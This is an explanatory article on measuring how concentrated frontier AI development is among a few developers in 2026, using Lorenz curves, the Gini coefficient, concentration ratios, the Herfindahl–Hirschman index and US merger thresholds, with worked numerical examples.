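# Measuring how concentrated frontier AI development is among a few developers

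## What it means to say that AI development is concentrated

Frontier AI development means training the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few organisations do this, so people often describe frontier AI as "concentrated". Economists have tools more than a century old for measuring concentration. Deciding which of several claims the word stands for, and then which figures to use, is harder than the arithmetic.

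### What a frontier developer does and needs

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability or training scale of the time (some laws set the threshold at a fixed amount of training computation). It starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer runs large amounts of text, images and other material through the network and adjusts the weights until it predicts that material well. It then trains the model further by rewarding useful answers and completed tasks. Finally, the developer sells access to the model over the internet or releases it as an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

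All of this takes compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. A developer needs it for the experiments used to decide how to build a model, for the training run, and for every answer the finished model gives a customer, but it does not have to own the chips. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: compute, infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services, data tools, models, and applications. It places OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier of models but finds that neither sells much compute or cloud infrastructure to others.

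Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026 gives an idea of what renting costs. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. The suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceXAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029.

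The workforce is small compared with these sums. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the same prospectus. Skilled researchers are scarce enough that teams inside a company compete for them. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported from an earlier draft that safety research and model development draw on the same limited pool of people, money and compute.

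Data comes from public and private collections, and sometimes from a competitor. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers likely include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers.

Frontier AI development also takes a lot of money. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, when its revenue was about $4.6 billion, and investors had to cover the gap. By mid-2026 it had raised $141.1 billion. These costs favour large firms, since developers pay most of them before the first sale and the cost per unit can drop as sales grow. Frost and colleagues give this as one reason why large firms tend to emerge in AI.

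### Who the developers are in December 2026

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual survey by a technology investor, describes the frontier as a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, fits that description. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in mid-November with a score of 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

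A different ranking gives a different set of leading developers. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth, and Anthropic had the remaining six of the top ten, including a model from February. OpenAI had none. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports these rankings and warns that the votes reflect taste rather than absolute ability. Even so, anyone who counts OpenAI as a frontier developer because of the first ranking should probably explain why the second does not also qualify Meta.

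Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, rank behind these four, but the size of the gap depends on the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the tests in its index, and the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of that open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best model with published weights trailed the leader by 26 points. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, a set of tasks carried out in a computer terminal. Measuring concentration requires deciding which developers count as frontier developers, and there is no obvious cutoff.

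### Three claims that share a word

Someone who calls AI concentrated may mean that few organisations build the leading models, that few sell access to them, or that few control what those models do. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) calls these concentration of development, service provision and control, and argues that each can vary independently of the others.

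If there were only one developer and it licensed its model to many hosts, development would be as concentrated as possible, but customers could still choose among sellers. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 through its own service and the clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Anyone with the hardware and a suitable licence can sell access to an open-weight model.

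Barnett uses "control" to mean deciding which tasks an AI system performs. It can range from one government or person directing every major system to billions of users each directing their own. In October 2024, Barnett thought that development was becoming concentrated, that there was moderately strong evidence of the same for services, and that control remained spread among users. Separating control from development and services mattered to Barnett because the fear that all powerful AIs might come to act as a single agent hostile to people presupposes concentrated control. A world with three developers and a billion independent users does not appear to meet that condition.

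A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Distinguishing ways AI can be concentrated* doubted that the third sense, control, is separate from the other two, since whoever builds or hosts a model can cut off its users. Barnett replied that Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but lets customers run more or less what they like because it depends on their payments. Contracts and law could restrict a host further, as they restrict a bank that holds someone's account. Barnett conceded that people may wrongly believe control is dispersed.

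A case from 2026 partly supports both the commenter and Barnett. Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed course after researchers objected. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* presents this as a warning about developers who come to see themselves as governors of the technology. As the commenter argued, the company could override its customers without their knowledge. But it also gave way under outside pressure, roughly as Barnett would predict.

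The measures in the following sections deal mainly with the first claim, that few organisations build frontier models. Counting developers does not settle whether this amounts to power.

### The choices behind any figure

Barnett suggested measuring how concentrated AI development is by the top developers' share of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. These shares can differ from one another. Any such figure depends on the developers counted, the quantity measured and the period covered.

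The choice of which developers to count can by itself determine the measured concentration. Suppose three developers each hold 30% of some total and seven smaller ones split the remaining 10%. The top three have a combined share of 0.9 if all ten are counted, but a share of 1 if the other seven are left out. A share calculated only among the leaders is always 1, so it would not change even if the other seven were ten times larger.

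Frost and colleagues found that a group of ten large US companies, including Apple, Tesla and Cisco, accounted for nearly 70% of recent investment deals in the market for AI models. The group excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because the method relied on filings that only publicly listed companies make, and both were then private. The 70% figure is a reasonable measure of how far listed technology giants reach into AI, but it would be close to useless as a measure of concentration among frontier developers.

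Concentration also depends on what counts as one developer. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its models, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out. Most tallies treat Google and Anthropic as separate developers, but someone interested in ownership might not want to.

The quantity used to measure concentration has to add up to a total, and benchmark scores do not. Scores of 65 and 60 show which of two models is ahead, but they are not shares of a pool of points divided between the developers. Chips, employees, papers, models, downloads and dollars can all be summed and split into shares, but the shares may differ greatly depending on which is counted. Yeni Şafak reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, while Anthropic alone took nearly two-thirds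 of the spending. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who counted text would conclude that closed models were in the minority, while one who counted spending would find a single dominant firm.

The period measured also matters. On the same platform, open models' share of traffic had been 13% in April, four months earlier. The lead on the Intelligence Index changes even faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on 27 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then overtook it, and by 13 November Claude Fable 5.2 had retaken first place for Anthropic, a change that PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A snapshot therefore shows only who was ahead that day. Long periods can also mislead. Anthropic's revenue went from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its share of all AI revenue since 2023 would average over very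 different stages of the company's growth.

There is also little reason to expect this picture to stay the same. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) argues that the structure of the AI market remains unsettled and describes four possible futures, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Today's frontier developers earn the profits implied by their valuations in only one of these futures. All four carry a risk of excessive concentration, though in some the risk is almost entirely among suppliers of chips and cloud services rather than model developers.

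Concentration is different from inequality. Inequality, which the Gini coefficient measures, is how unevenly a quantity is spread over the developers counted, whatever their number. Concentration, which the Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures, is how far a few developers hold that quantity, so it also depends on how many developers there are. If two developers each hold half of all the chips, the distribution is perfectly equal and highly concentrated. If a thousand start-ups with a handful of chips each are then added, inequality rises sharply while concentration barely changes. Using one measure as evidence of the other can therefore get even the direction of a change wrong.

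### Why people want the number

Competition policy is the oldest use of concentration measures. Authorities look at concentration when they judge mergers and access to scarce inputs. In AI, the stakes include consumer choice, innovation and the resilience of services that many others rely on (Gambacorta and Shreeti, *The AI supply chain*). Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a downturn unless regulators act first.

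Others want to know how many firms a rule or agreement would have to bind. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic thinks most of its proposals for slowing frontier development make sense only if the whole industry joins in. That is easier to arrange among four companies than among forty. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown would entrench the few leading companies just as others were catching up.

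The third motive is unease about private power. Konwinski objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier, what those people may research, and how much of the technology the rest of society may see.

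## The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient is the best-known measure of inequality, and analysts have applied it to AI hiring and to the ties between AI organisations. It condenses a graph, the Lorenz curve, into one number. The American economist Max Lorenz published the graph in 1905 to compare distributions of income and wealth. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini studied the average difference between pairs of quantities in 1912 and proposed an index based on it in 1914. Most people now use a slightly different version that Gini's collaborator Gaetano Pietra derived in 1915, as Pellegrino recounts in *The Gini coefficient* (2024). Gini called the index a "concentration ratio", a name economists now give to the combined share of the largest firms.

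### Drawing the curve

In a hypothetical market, eight developers own all the AI chips, with shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Ranking the developers from smallest to largest and adding up their shares in that order gives the total held by each developer together with all the smaller ones.

| Rank | Share | Fraction of developers | Cumulative share | Rank × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
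| 1 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.250 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.375 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 2.40 |

The Lorenz curve plots the cumulative share of chips (vertical axis) against the fraction of developers (horizontal axis), with straight lines joining the points from (0, 0) onward. For example, the fourth row gives the point (0.5, 0.20), because the smaller half of the developers own a fifth of the chips.

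If all eight developers were the same size, the points would lie on the diagonal, which is called the line of equal shares. Otherwise the curve falls below it. The slope of each segment is that developer's share divided by the average share. The last segment has a slope of 0.30/0.125 = 2.4, so the largest developer is 2.4 times the average size.

### From the curve to a number

The Gini coefficient, G, is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. The triangle under the diagonal has an area of one half, so doubling gives a scale that starts at 0 and approaches 1.

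The area under the curve consists of eight vertical strips, each 1/8 wide. A strip's area is its width times the average of its left and right heights. The total area is therefore the sum of the cumulative shares minus one half, all divided by eight: (2.85 − 0.5)/8 = 0.294. That leaves an area of 0.206 between the curve and the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice this area, or about 0.41.

There is also a formula that needs no graph. With n developers, where xᵢ is the quantity held by the i-th smallest:

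G = 2Σ(i·xᵢ)/(nΣxᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

The last column of the table adds up to 6.15 and the shares add up to 1, so G = 12.3/8 − 9/8 = 0.4125, the same as before.

The two methods always agree. The smallest developer's share is part of all n cumulative shares, the next one's is part of n − 1 of them, and the largest developer's is part of only the last. If the shares add up to 1, the cumulative shares therefore add up to n + 1 − Σ(i·xᵢ). The area under the curve is this sum, less one half, divided by n. G is 1 minus twice that area:

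G = 1 − 2(n + ½ − Σ(i·xᵢ))/n = 2Σ(i·xᵢ)/n − (n + 1)/n

Gini's work on differences gives the coefficient a more intuitive meaning. It is the average difference in share between two developers drawn at random, divided by twice the average share. The same developer can be drawn twice. In the example, the average difference is 0.103 and twice the average share is 0.25, which again gives a coefficient of 0.41.

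### Why a short list needs care

The Gini coefficient for n developers can be at most (n − 1)/n. If one developer owned everything, the Lorenz curve would run along the bottom of the graph and rise only over the last segment, which is 1/n wide. That leaves a triangle under the curve, which keeps the coefficient below 1. For the millions of incomes in a country, the difference from 1 is negligible, but the maximum is 0.9 for ten developers, 0.8 for five and 0.5 for two. Someone used to income statistics might take a coefficient of 0.8 among five developers to be high but short of the extreme, when it means that one developer has everything.

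The usual correction is to multiply G by n/(n − 1), which raises the example from 0.41 to 0.47. This restores Gini's own index, which was exactly 1 at maximum inequality for any number of cases, as can be seen in the English translation of his 1914 paper, which Giorgi (2005) introduced in *Reasons for a translation*. Bertoli-Barsotti, Gagolewski and colleagues (2024), in *Gini-stable Lorenz curves and their relation to the generalised Pareto distribution*, interpret the corrected coefficient by imagining that each member of a group can swap places with a randomly chosen other member, and declines if the swap would be a loss. The coefficient is the sum of everyone's expected gains, measured in shares of the total.

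Group size also affects the Gini coefficient when it is well below its maximum. In *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, Deltas (2003) showed that the uncorrected coefficient tends to be too low in small groups when sizes follow any of three common distributions, and argued that the problem is much more general. For example, the exponential distribution, in which small sizes are common and large ones increasingly rare, has a true Gini coefficient of 0.5. Five developers with sizes drawn from it would have an uncorrected coefficient of 0.40 on average, and ten would have 0.45. An analyst who counted five developers one year and ten the next could therefore report rising inequality when only the number of developers counted had changed. Deltas thinks this bias has often misled people about trends in industry concentration.

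The correction removes the bias entirely in the exponential case, but in general it only reduces the bias. According to Deltas, the remaining error can be in either direction.

The correction also has a drawback. If every developer splits into two equal halves, the Lorenz curve and the uncorrected coefficient stay the same, but the corrected coefficient in the example falls from 0.47 to 0.44. Pellegrino suggests this may be why Pietra's version prevailed over Gini's.

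The two versions can also rank the inequality of two groups differently. Two developers with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 have a corrected coefficient of 0.33, and so do five with shares of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The uncorrected coefficients are 0.17 for the two developers and 0.27 for the five, and the five developers' Lorenz curve is lower everywhere between its ends. Both versions give the same ranking when the groups have the same number of developers. When the numbers differ, it is probably best to give both coefficients along with the number of developers.

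### What moves the coefficient

Most inequality measures in common use obey the transfer principle, which requires that inequality fall when a larger developer gives something to a smaller one without reversing their order. In the example, moving 0.02 from the largest developer to the smallest lowers G from 0.41 to 0.38.

How much a transfer lowers G depends on how many ranks apart the two developers are, not on how much they own. Moving 0.01 from the largest developer to the third largest lowers G by 0.005, and so does moving 0.01 from the third smallest to the smallest. Anyone worried about the leaders would presumably care more about the first transfer, but the Gini coefficient weights both equally.

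The coefficient is also independent of scale. If every developer's stock of chips grows tenfold, G stays the same, so it makes no difference whether the data are in single chips or thousands of chips. But converting a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, a common unit based on one Nvidia chip, can change G because it multiplies different developers' holdings by different factors.

Because the coefficient is scale independent, it measures relative gaps. Suppose the total number of chips doubles and the eight developers split the new ones equally. Each developer's lead over the next, counted in chips, stays the same, but G falls by half, to 0.21. Whether the market has become more equal depends on whether ratios or absolute gaps matter. For training a model of a given size, the absolute number of chips may matter more.

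Grouped data are another source of error. Official statistics often report how much each size class holds without listing its members, and treating everyone in a class as equal hides the inequality within it. For Gini's 1914 paper, Pietra calculated the index for private land holdings in the Australian state of Victoria using different numbers of classes. The index was 69.0% with thirty classes, 67.8% with ten and 58.1% with four.

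Tallies of AI developers can have the same problem when the smaller ones are grouped under "other". If the four smallest developers in the example appeared only as a combined share of 0.20, splitting that share equally among them would give a G of 0.39, close to the true value. Treating "other" as a single developer would give a G of 0.20, less than half the true value.

### What one number hides

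Markets with the same Gini coefficient can have different structures. For example, a market with four developers has a Gini coefficient of 0.15 whether their shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 or 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. In the first case, three developers are tied for the lead, while in the second, one developer is twice the size of each of its rivals.

The Lorenz curves plot cumulative shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 for the first market and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 for the second. The first curve starts lower because the first market's smallest developer has a smaller share. It meets the second curve at the halfway point, then stays higher until both reach 1 because no single developer dominates the first market. The areas between the curves on either side of the halfway point are equal, so the two markets have the same Gini coefficient.

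The contrast can be much starker in larger groups. *A universal model for the Lorenz curve with novel applications for datasets* (Sitthiyot and Holasut, 2023) describes a hypothetical society in which one person has an income of 99 units and 99 others have one unit each. Its Gini coefficient is 0.49. A society in which 49 people have nothing and the other 51 have equal incomes has the same coefficient. If these were AI developers, the first case would be one developer with half the market and 99 small ones sharing the rest, while the second would be 51 equal competitors and 49 firms with no market share.

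Lorenz curves can also cross when the Gini coefficients differ. In *Inequality Measures*, Banerjee, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2020) compare four people with incomes of 20, 20, 30 and 50 with another four who have 15, 15, 42 and 48. The second group has the higher Gini coefficient, 0.26 against 0.21, but its richest member has a smaller share of the total, 40% against 42%. Ranking the groups by the leader's share alone would therefore reverse the order.

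Other inequality measures do not settle which distribution is more unequal, because they weight parts of the curve differently. The World Bank book *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* compares two sets of six incomes. The Gini coefficient is slightly higher for the first set, at 0.282 against 0.280. An Atkinson measure, which is more sensitive to the smallest incomes, is higher for the second, at 0.132 against 0.127. The two four-developer markets have the same Gini coefficient, but this Atkinson measure is 0.09 for the one with the laggard and 0.05 for the one with the leader.

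The choice of measure does not affect the ranking when one distribution Lorenz-dominates another, meaning that its curve is nowhere lower and is higher in at least one place. Every measure with four basic properties then ranks the dominant distribution as more equal. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* lists these properties as the transfer principle, scale invariance, symmetry (it does not matter which developer holds which share) and population invariance (copying every developer changes nothing). The uncorrected Gini coefficient has all four, but the corrected one lacks population invariance, which is why it could give a tie between the groups of two and five developers.

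If two lists have the same length and total, and one list's Lorenz curve dominates the other's, a series of transfers from larger developers to smaller ones can turn the more unequal distribution into the more equal one. Each transfer lowers any measure that obeys the transfer principle. Scale invariance extends the result to lists with different totals, and population invariance extends it to lists of different lengths, since an analyst can copy the entries in each list until the lengths match.

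Lorenz's 1905 paper, as Pellegrino describes it, has examples of both crossing and non-crossing curves. The curves for Prussian incomes in 1892 and 1901 do not cross, and they show more inequality in 1901. The curves for a made-up pair of distributions with ten incomes do cross. Gini thought crossing was a minor problem when comparing similar things, such as incomes in two countries, and a serious one when comparing different things. Comparing developers' shares of chips with their shares of papers or staff seems closer to the second case.

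It is therefore worth checking whether the Lorenz curves cross before relying on a difference between two Gini coefficients. The check is easy here because there are so few frontier developers that the full list of their shares usually fits on one line. A coefficient published without that list omits information that would have been easy to include.

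## Concentration ratios, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and the effective number of developers

The Gini coefficient is 0 whether there are two developers of equal size or two hundred. Economists who study markets usually want a measure that distinguishes these cases, so they prefer concentration ratios and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI).

### Adding up the largest shares

The concentration ratio CRk is the combined share of the k largest developers. In a hypothetical market of eight developers, with shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, CR1 is 0.30 and CR4 is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.80. To calculate CRk, an analyst needs only the sizes of the k largest developers and the market total, which helps when small developers publish nothing about themselves.

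The ratio does not depend on how the leaders divide their combined share. CR4 would still be 0.80 if the top four had 0.20 each, or if one had 0.50 and the other three 0.10 each, though most people would call the second market more concentrated.

The choice of k is also arbitrary and can reverse a ranking. Of the two four-developer markets with equal Gini coefficients, the one with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 is more concentrated by CR1 (0.4 against 0.3), but the one with shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 is more concentrated by CR3 (0.9 against 0.8). Plotting CRk for every k gives a concentration curve. It resembles a Lorenz curve, but it starts from the largest developer, and its horizontal axis shows the number of developers rather than the fraction. The choice of k can reverse a ranking only if the two markets' concentration curves cross, as they do here.

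### Squaring the shares

The HHI uses every share. It is the sum of their squares:

HHI = Σsᵢ² = 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0064 + 0.0036 + 0.0016 + 0.0004 = 0.197

Squaring gives large shares more weight. The largest developer owns 30% of the chips but accounts for 46% of the index, while the four smallest own 20% of the chips and account for 6% of it. Competition authorities usually square percentages instead of fractions, so an index of 0.197 becomes 1,970 points out of a maximum of 10,000.

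Albert Hirschman used the square root of this sum in 1945 to study how much countries' trade depended on a few partners. Orris Herfindahl used the sum itself in a 1950 doctoral thesis on the American steel industry.

The HHI is also the probability that two chips picked at random belong to the same developer, if the first is put back before the second is picked. The chance that both belong to the largest developer is 0.30 × 0.30, and adding the corresponding chances for the other seven developers gives 0.197, or about one in five. This is also the average share held by the owner of a randomly picked chip, 19.7%, compared with 12.5% for the average developer.

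Cournot's model of competition gives another reason to square the shares. In the model, firms sell identical products, and each decides how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given. A firm's profit margin is then its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The average margin, weighted by market share, is the HHI divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, the eight developers would have an average margin of about 10%. Frontier models are not identical products, so this is at best a rough guide to what their developers can charge. The result also doesn't apply to an HHI calculated from research papers or hires.

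### The effective number of developers

If n developers are equal, each has a share of 1/n and the HHI is n × (1/n)² = 1/n. The reciprocal of the HHI is therefore the number of equal developers that would produce the same index, which economists call the effective number. In the example it is 1/0.197, or about 5.1, so by this measure the eight unequal developers are about as concentrated as five equal ones. Redistributing shares among the top four changes the effective number but not CR4. The effective number would be 5.8 if the top four had 0.20 each, and 3.4 if the leader had 0.50 and the other three had 0.10 each.

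The effective number is easier to picture than the HHI, but it is not quite a head count. Aoyama (2021), in *XRP Network and Proposal of Flow Index*, a study of cryptocurrency transactions, examined how it changes as a newcomer to a group of m equal members grows to match them. The effective number is (m + r)²/(m + r²), where r is the newcomer's size relative to each of the others. With four equal developers, a newcomer half their size raises the effective number from 4 to 4.76, and growing to full size adds only another 0.24. Likewise, if one of five equal developers lost half its chips, the effective number would fall only from 5 to 4.76.

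Aoyama regarded this as a defect and proposed a replacement, the sum of the 19th powers of the shares divided by the sum of their 20th powers. It comes very close to 4.5 when the newcomer is half-sized, but such high powers give almost no weight to any but the largest shares. For the eight developers it gives 3.35, almost the same as the 3.33 from dividing 1 by the leader's share. It is probably better to keep 1/HHI and remember that a mid-sized developer counts for more than its size would suggest.

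### A family of effective numbers

Squaring is only one way to weight the shares. In *Concentration in Modern Industry* (1977), the economists Leslie Hannah and John Kay proposed a general formula, which ecologists also use to count species:

N_a = (Σsᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a))

The outer exponent ensures that n developers with equal shares have an effective number of n, whatever the value of a. At a = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as a approaches 1 the result approaches exp(−Σsᵢ ln sᵢ), the exponential of the shares' entropy.

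| a | N_a in the example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | The number of developers, whatever their size |
| 1 | 6.1 | The exponential of the entropy |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1/HHI |
| ∞ | 3.3 | 1 divided by the largest share |

Raising a gives more weight to the largest developers. The largest share in the example is 15 times the smallest, but the ratio grows to 225 when the shares are squared and 3,375 when they are cubed. N_a therefore falls as a rises, unless all the developers have equal shares, in which case it stays the same. A wide gap between the top and bottom rows of the table is a sign of inequality.

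The value of a can decide which of two markets ranks as more concentrated. The two four-developer markets also have the same HHI, 0.28. At a = 1, the market with three tied leaders is slightly more concentrated, with an effective number of 3.72 against 3.79, because its smallest developer is so small. At a = ∞, the market with a single leader is more concentrated, with an effective number of 2.5 against 3.3. Someone who fears a single dominant developer should choose a high value of a. Someone who wants to know how many organisations could train a dangerous model without help from the others might prefer a low value, or a count of the developers above some minimum size.

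### When developers enter or leave

Suppose the four smallest developers shut down and the other four keep their chips. The survivors' shares become 0.375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125. Alternatively, suppose all eight stay and 92 more enter, together holding 1% of all chips.

| | Eight developers | Four smallest leave | 92 tiny ones enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 8 | 4 | 100 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
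| CR4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| HHI | 0.197 | 0.289 | 0.193 |
| Effective number (1/HHI) | 5.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

When half the developers leave, the Gini coefficient falls by almost half while the HHI rises by almost half. Both changes are correct, since the four remaining developers are closer to each other in size than the original eight were, and there are fewer of them. An analyst who used the Gini coefficient to measure concentration would wrongly report that concentration had fallen. Correcting for small groups does not fix this, since the corrected coefficient also falls, from 0.47 to 0.29.

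The 92 entrants raise the Gini coefficient almost to its maximum, although the original eight still have 99% of the chips. But the HHI falls slightly.

The HHI can be split into two parts that show where the disagreement comes from. Since the shares add up to 1, the squared distances of the shares from their average, 1/n, add up to HHI − 1/n. The variance of the shares, σ², is this sum divided by n. Therefore:

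HHI = 1/n + nσ²

The first term depends only on the number of developers, and the second is larger when their shares are more uneven. In the example, the HHI of 0.197 is 0.125 + 0.072. After the four exits it is 0.250 + 0.039, so unevenness has fallen, as the Gini coefficient suggests, but the smaller number of developers raises the HHI by more. After the 92 entries it is 0.010 + 0.183, because the large fall in the first term and the large rise in the second almost cancel.

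Some analysts use a normalised HHI, (HHI − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n), which runs from 0 to 1 for any number of developers. This removes the 1/n term, and with it most of what made the index a measure of concentration. Two equal developers and three equal developers both score 0. Adding the 92 entrants more than doubles the normalised index, from 0.08 to 0.18, so readers of a published HHI need to know which version it is.

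### A few leaders and a long fringe

This matters a great deal in frontier AI, where a few developers lead and an analyst could extend the list below them almost indefinitely with start-ups, universities and small companies. If these smaller developers hold practically nothing, the Gini coefficient for the example becomes 1 − 4.7/N, where N is the number of developers on the list. The coefficient is 0.91 for a list of 50 and above 0.99 for a list of 1,000. A very high Gini coefficient for AI developers may therefore depend more on the length of the list than on the leaders.

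The HHI responds to the entrants' combined share of chips rather than to their number. If the 92 entrants held half of all chips instead of 1%, the HHI would fall to 0.052 and the effective number of developers would rise to 19.

This also makes the HHI usable when data on small developers are missing. Suppose an analyst knows the top four shares in the example but not how the remaining 0.20 is divided. None of the other developers can have more than 0.10, or it would be in the top four. The HHI is therefore at most 0.205, when two developers have 0.10 each, and it falls towards 0.185 as the remainder is split among more and smaller developers. The effective number is between 4.9 and 5.4, whereas the Gini coefficient could be anything from 0.25 to nearly 1.

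The HHI or a concentration ratio therefore seems a much safer choice than the Gini coefficient for comparing the leaders' dominance of a field over time. Neither the HHI nor a concentration ratio is much use for studying the fringe. A start-up with 0.1% of all chips adds one millionth to the HHI, even if it is growing fast enough to become a leader in two years.

### What a concentration measure should do

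Marshall Hall and Nicolaus Tideman listed six conditions for a measure of concentration in *Measures of Concentration* (1967). The measure should be a single number between 0 and 1 that depends on firms' shares, not on the absolute size of the industry. It should rise when a larger firm gains share from a smaller one and fall as the number of equal firms grows. If every firm splits into K equal parts, it should fall to 1/K of its previous value.

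Hannah and Kay's conditions overlap with these but deal more directly with firms that enter, leave or merge. The measure should be higher for one industry than another if its concentration curve is above the other's everywhere. A merger should raise the measure, and the entry of a small firm should lower it, with a smaller effect the smaller the firm is.

| Condition | CR4 | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
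| Rises when a larger developer gains from a smaller one | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Falls as the number of equal developers grows | Only above four | Yes | No |
| Halves when every developer splits in two | No | Yes | No |
| Rises after any merger | Not always | Yes | No |
| Falls when a small developer enters | Usually | Yes | No |
| Hardly changes when a negligible developer enters | Yes | Yes | No |

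The Gini coefficient's failures are substantial. If the two smallest developers in the example merge, it falls from 0.41 to 0.33, while the HHI rises slightly, from 0.197 to 0.199. Adding a ninth developer with practically no chips raises the Gini coefficient from 0.41 to 0.48. CR4 handles entry better, but it does not reflect any merger or transfer that leaves the top four's combined share unchanged.

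The condition on small entrants needs a definition of "small", because a large entrant can make a market more concentrated. If the newcomer takes a share e and the others shrink in proportion, the HHI falls only if e is less than 2 × HHI/(1 + HHI). In the example the limit is 33%, so a newcomer with 40% of all chips would raise the HHI to 0.231.

None of this makes the Gini coefficient a bad measure of inequality. When every developer splits into equal halves, an inequality measure has to stay the same (population invariance), whereas a concentration measure has to fall by half. No measure can do both unless it is always 0.

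Hall and Tideman's own index equals 1/(n(1 − G)), where n is the number of developers and G is the uncorrected Gini coefficient. It is 0.213 for the eight developers, 0.320 after the four exits and 0.174 after the 92 entries. It moves in the same direction as the HHI each time, though it is more sensitive to small developers. A reader can therefore calculate this measure of concentration from a published Gini coefficient and the number of developers, without knowing their shares.

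### The thresholds in US merger law

People often compare an HHI with the thresholds that American competition authorities use to screen mergers. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 classifies a market with an HHI above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures exceed the thresholds.

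A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, because (a + b)² is a² + b² + 2ab. If the eight developers competed in a market with these shares, the market would already be highly concentrated, with an HHI of 1,970. If the largest developer bought the smallest, the merger would trigger the presumption, since the HHI would rise by 2 × 30 × 2 = 120. If the second largest bought the smallest, the HHI would rise by exactly 100, which is just within the limit.

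Five equal firms have an HHI of 2,000 and six have 1,667, so the threshold of 1,800 corresponds to an effective number of about 5.6. The threshold is a convention, which the Justice Department traces to guidelines from 1982. In 2010 the agencies raised the thresholds to 2,500 points and an increase of 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In 2023 they returned to the old ones, citing experience and evidence gathered since 2010 without saying what it was. Under the 2010 thresholds, the largest developer in the example could have bought the smallest without triggering any presumption. Duane Morris' *Competition Review for Bank Mergers involving National Banks* (2026) describes a different screen for banks, which uses shares of deposits and combines the 1,800-point level with an increase of more than 200.

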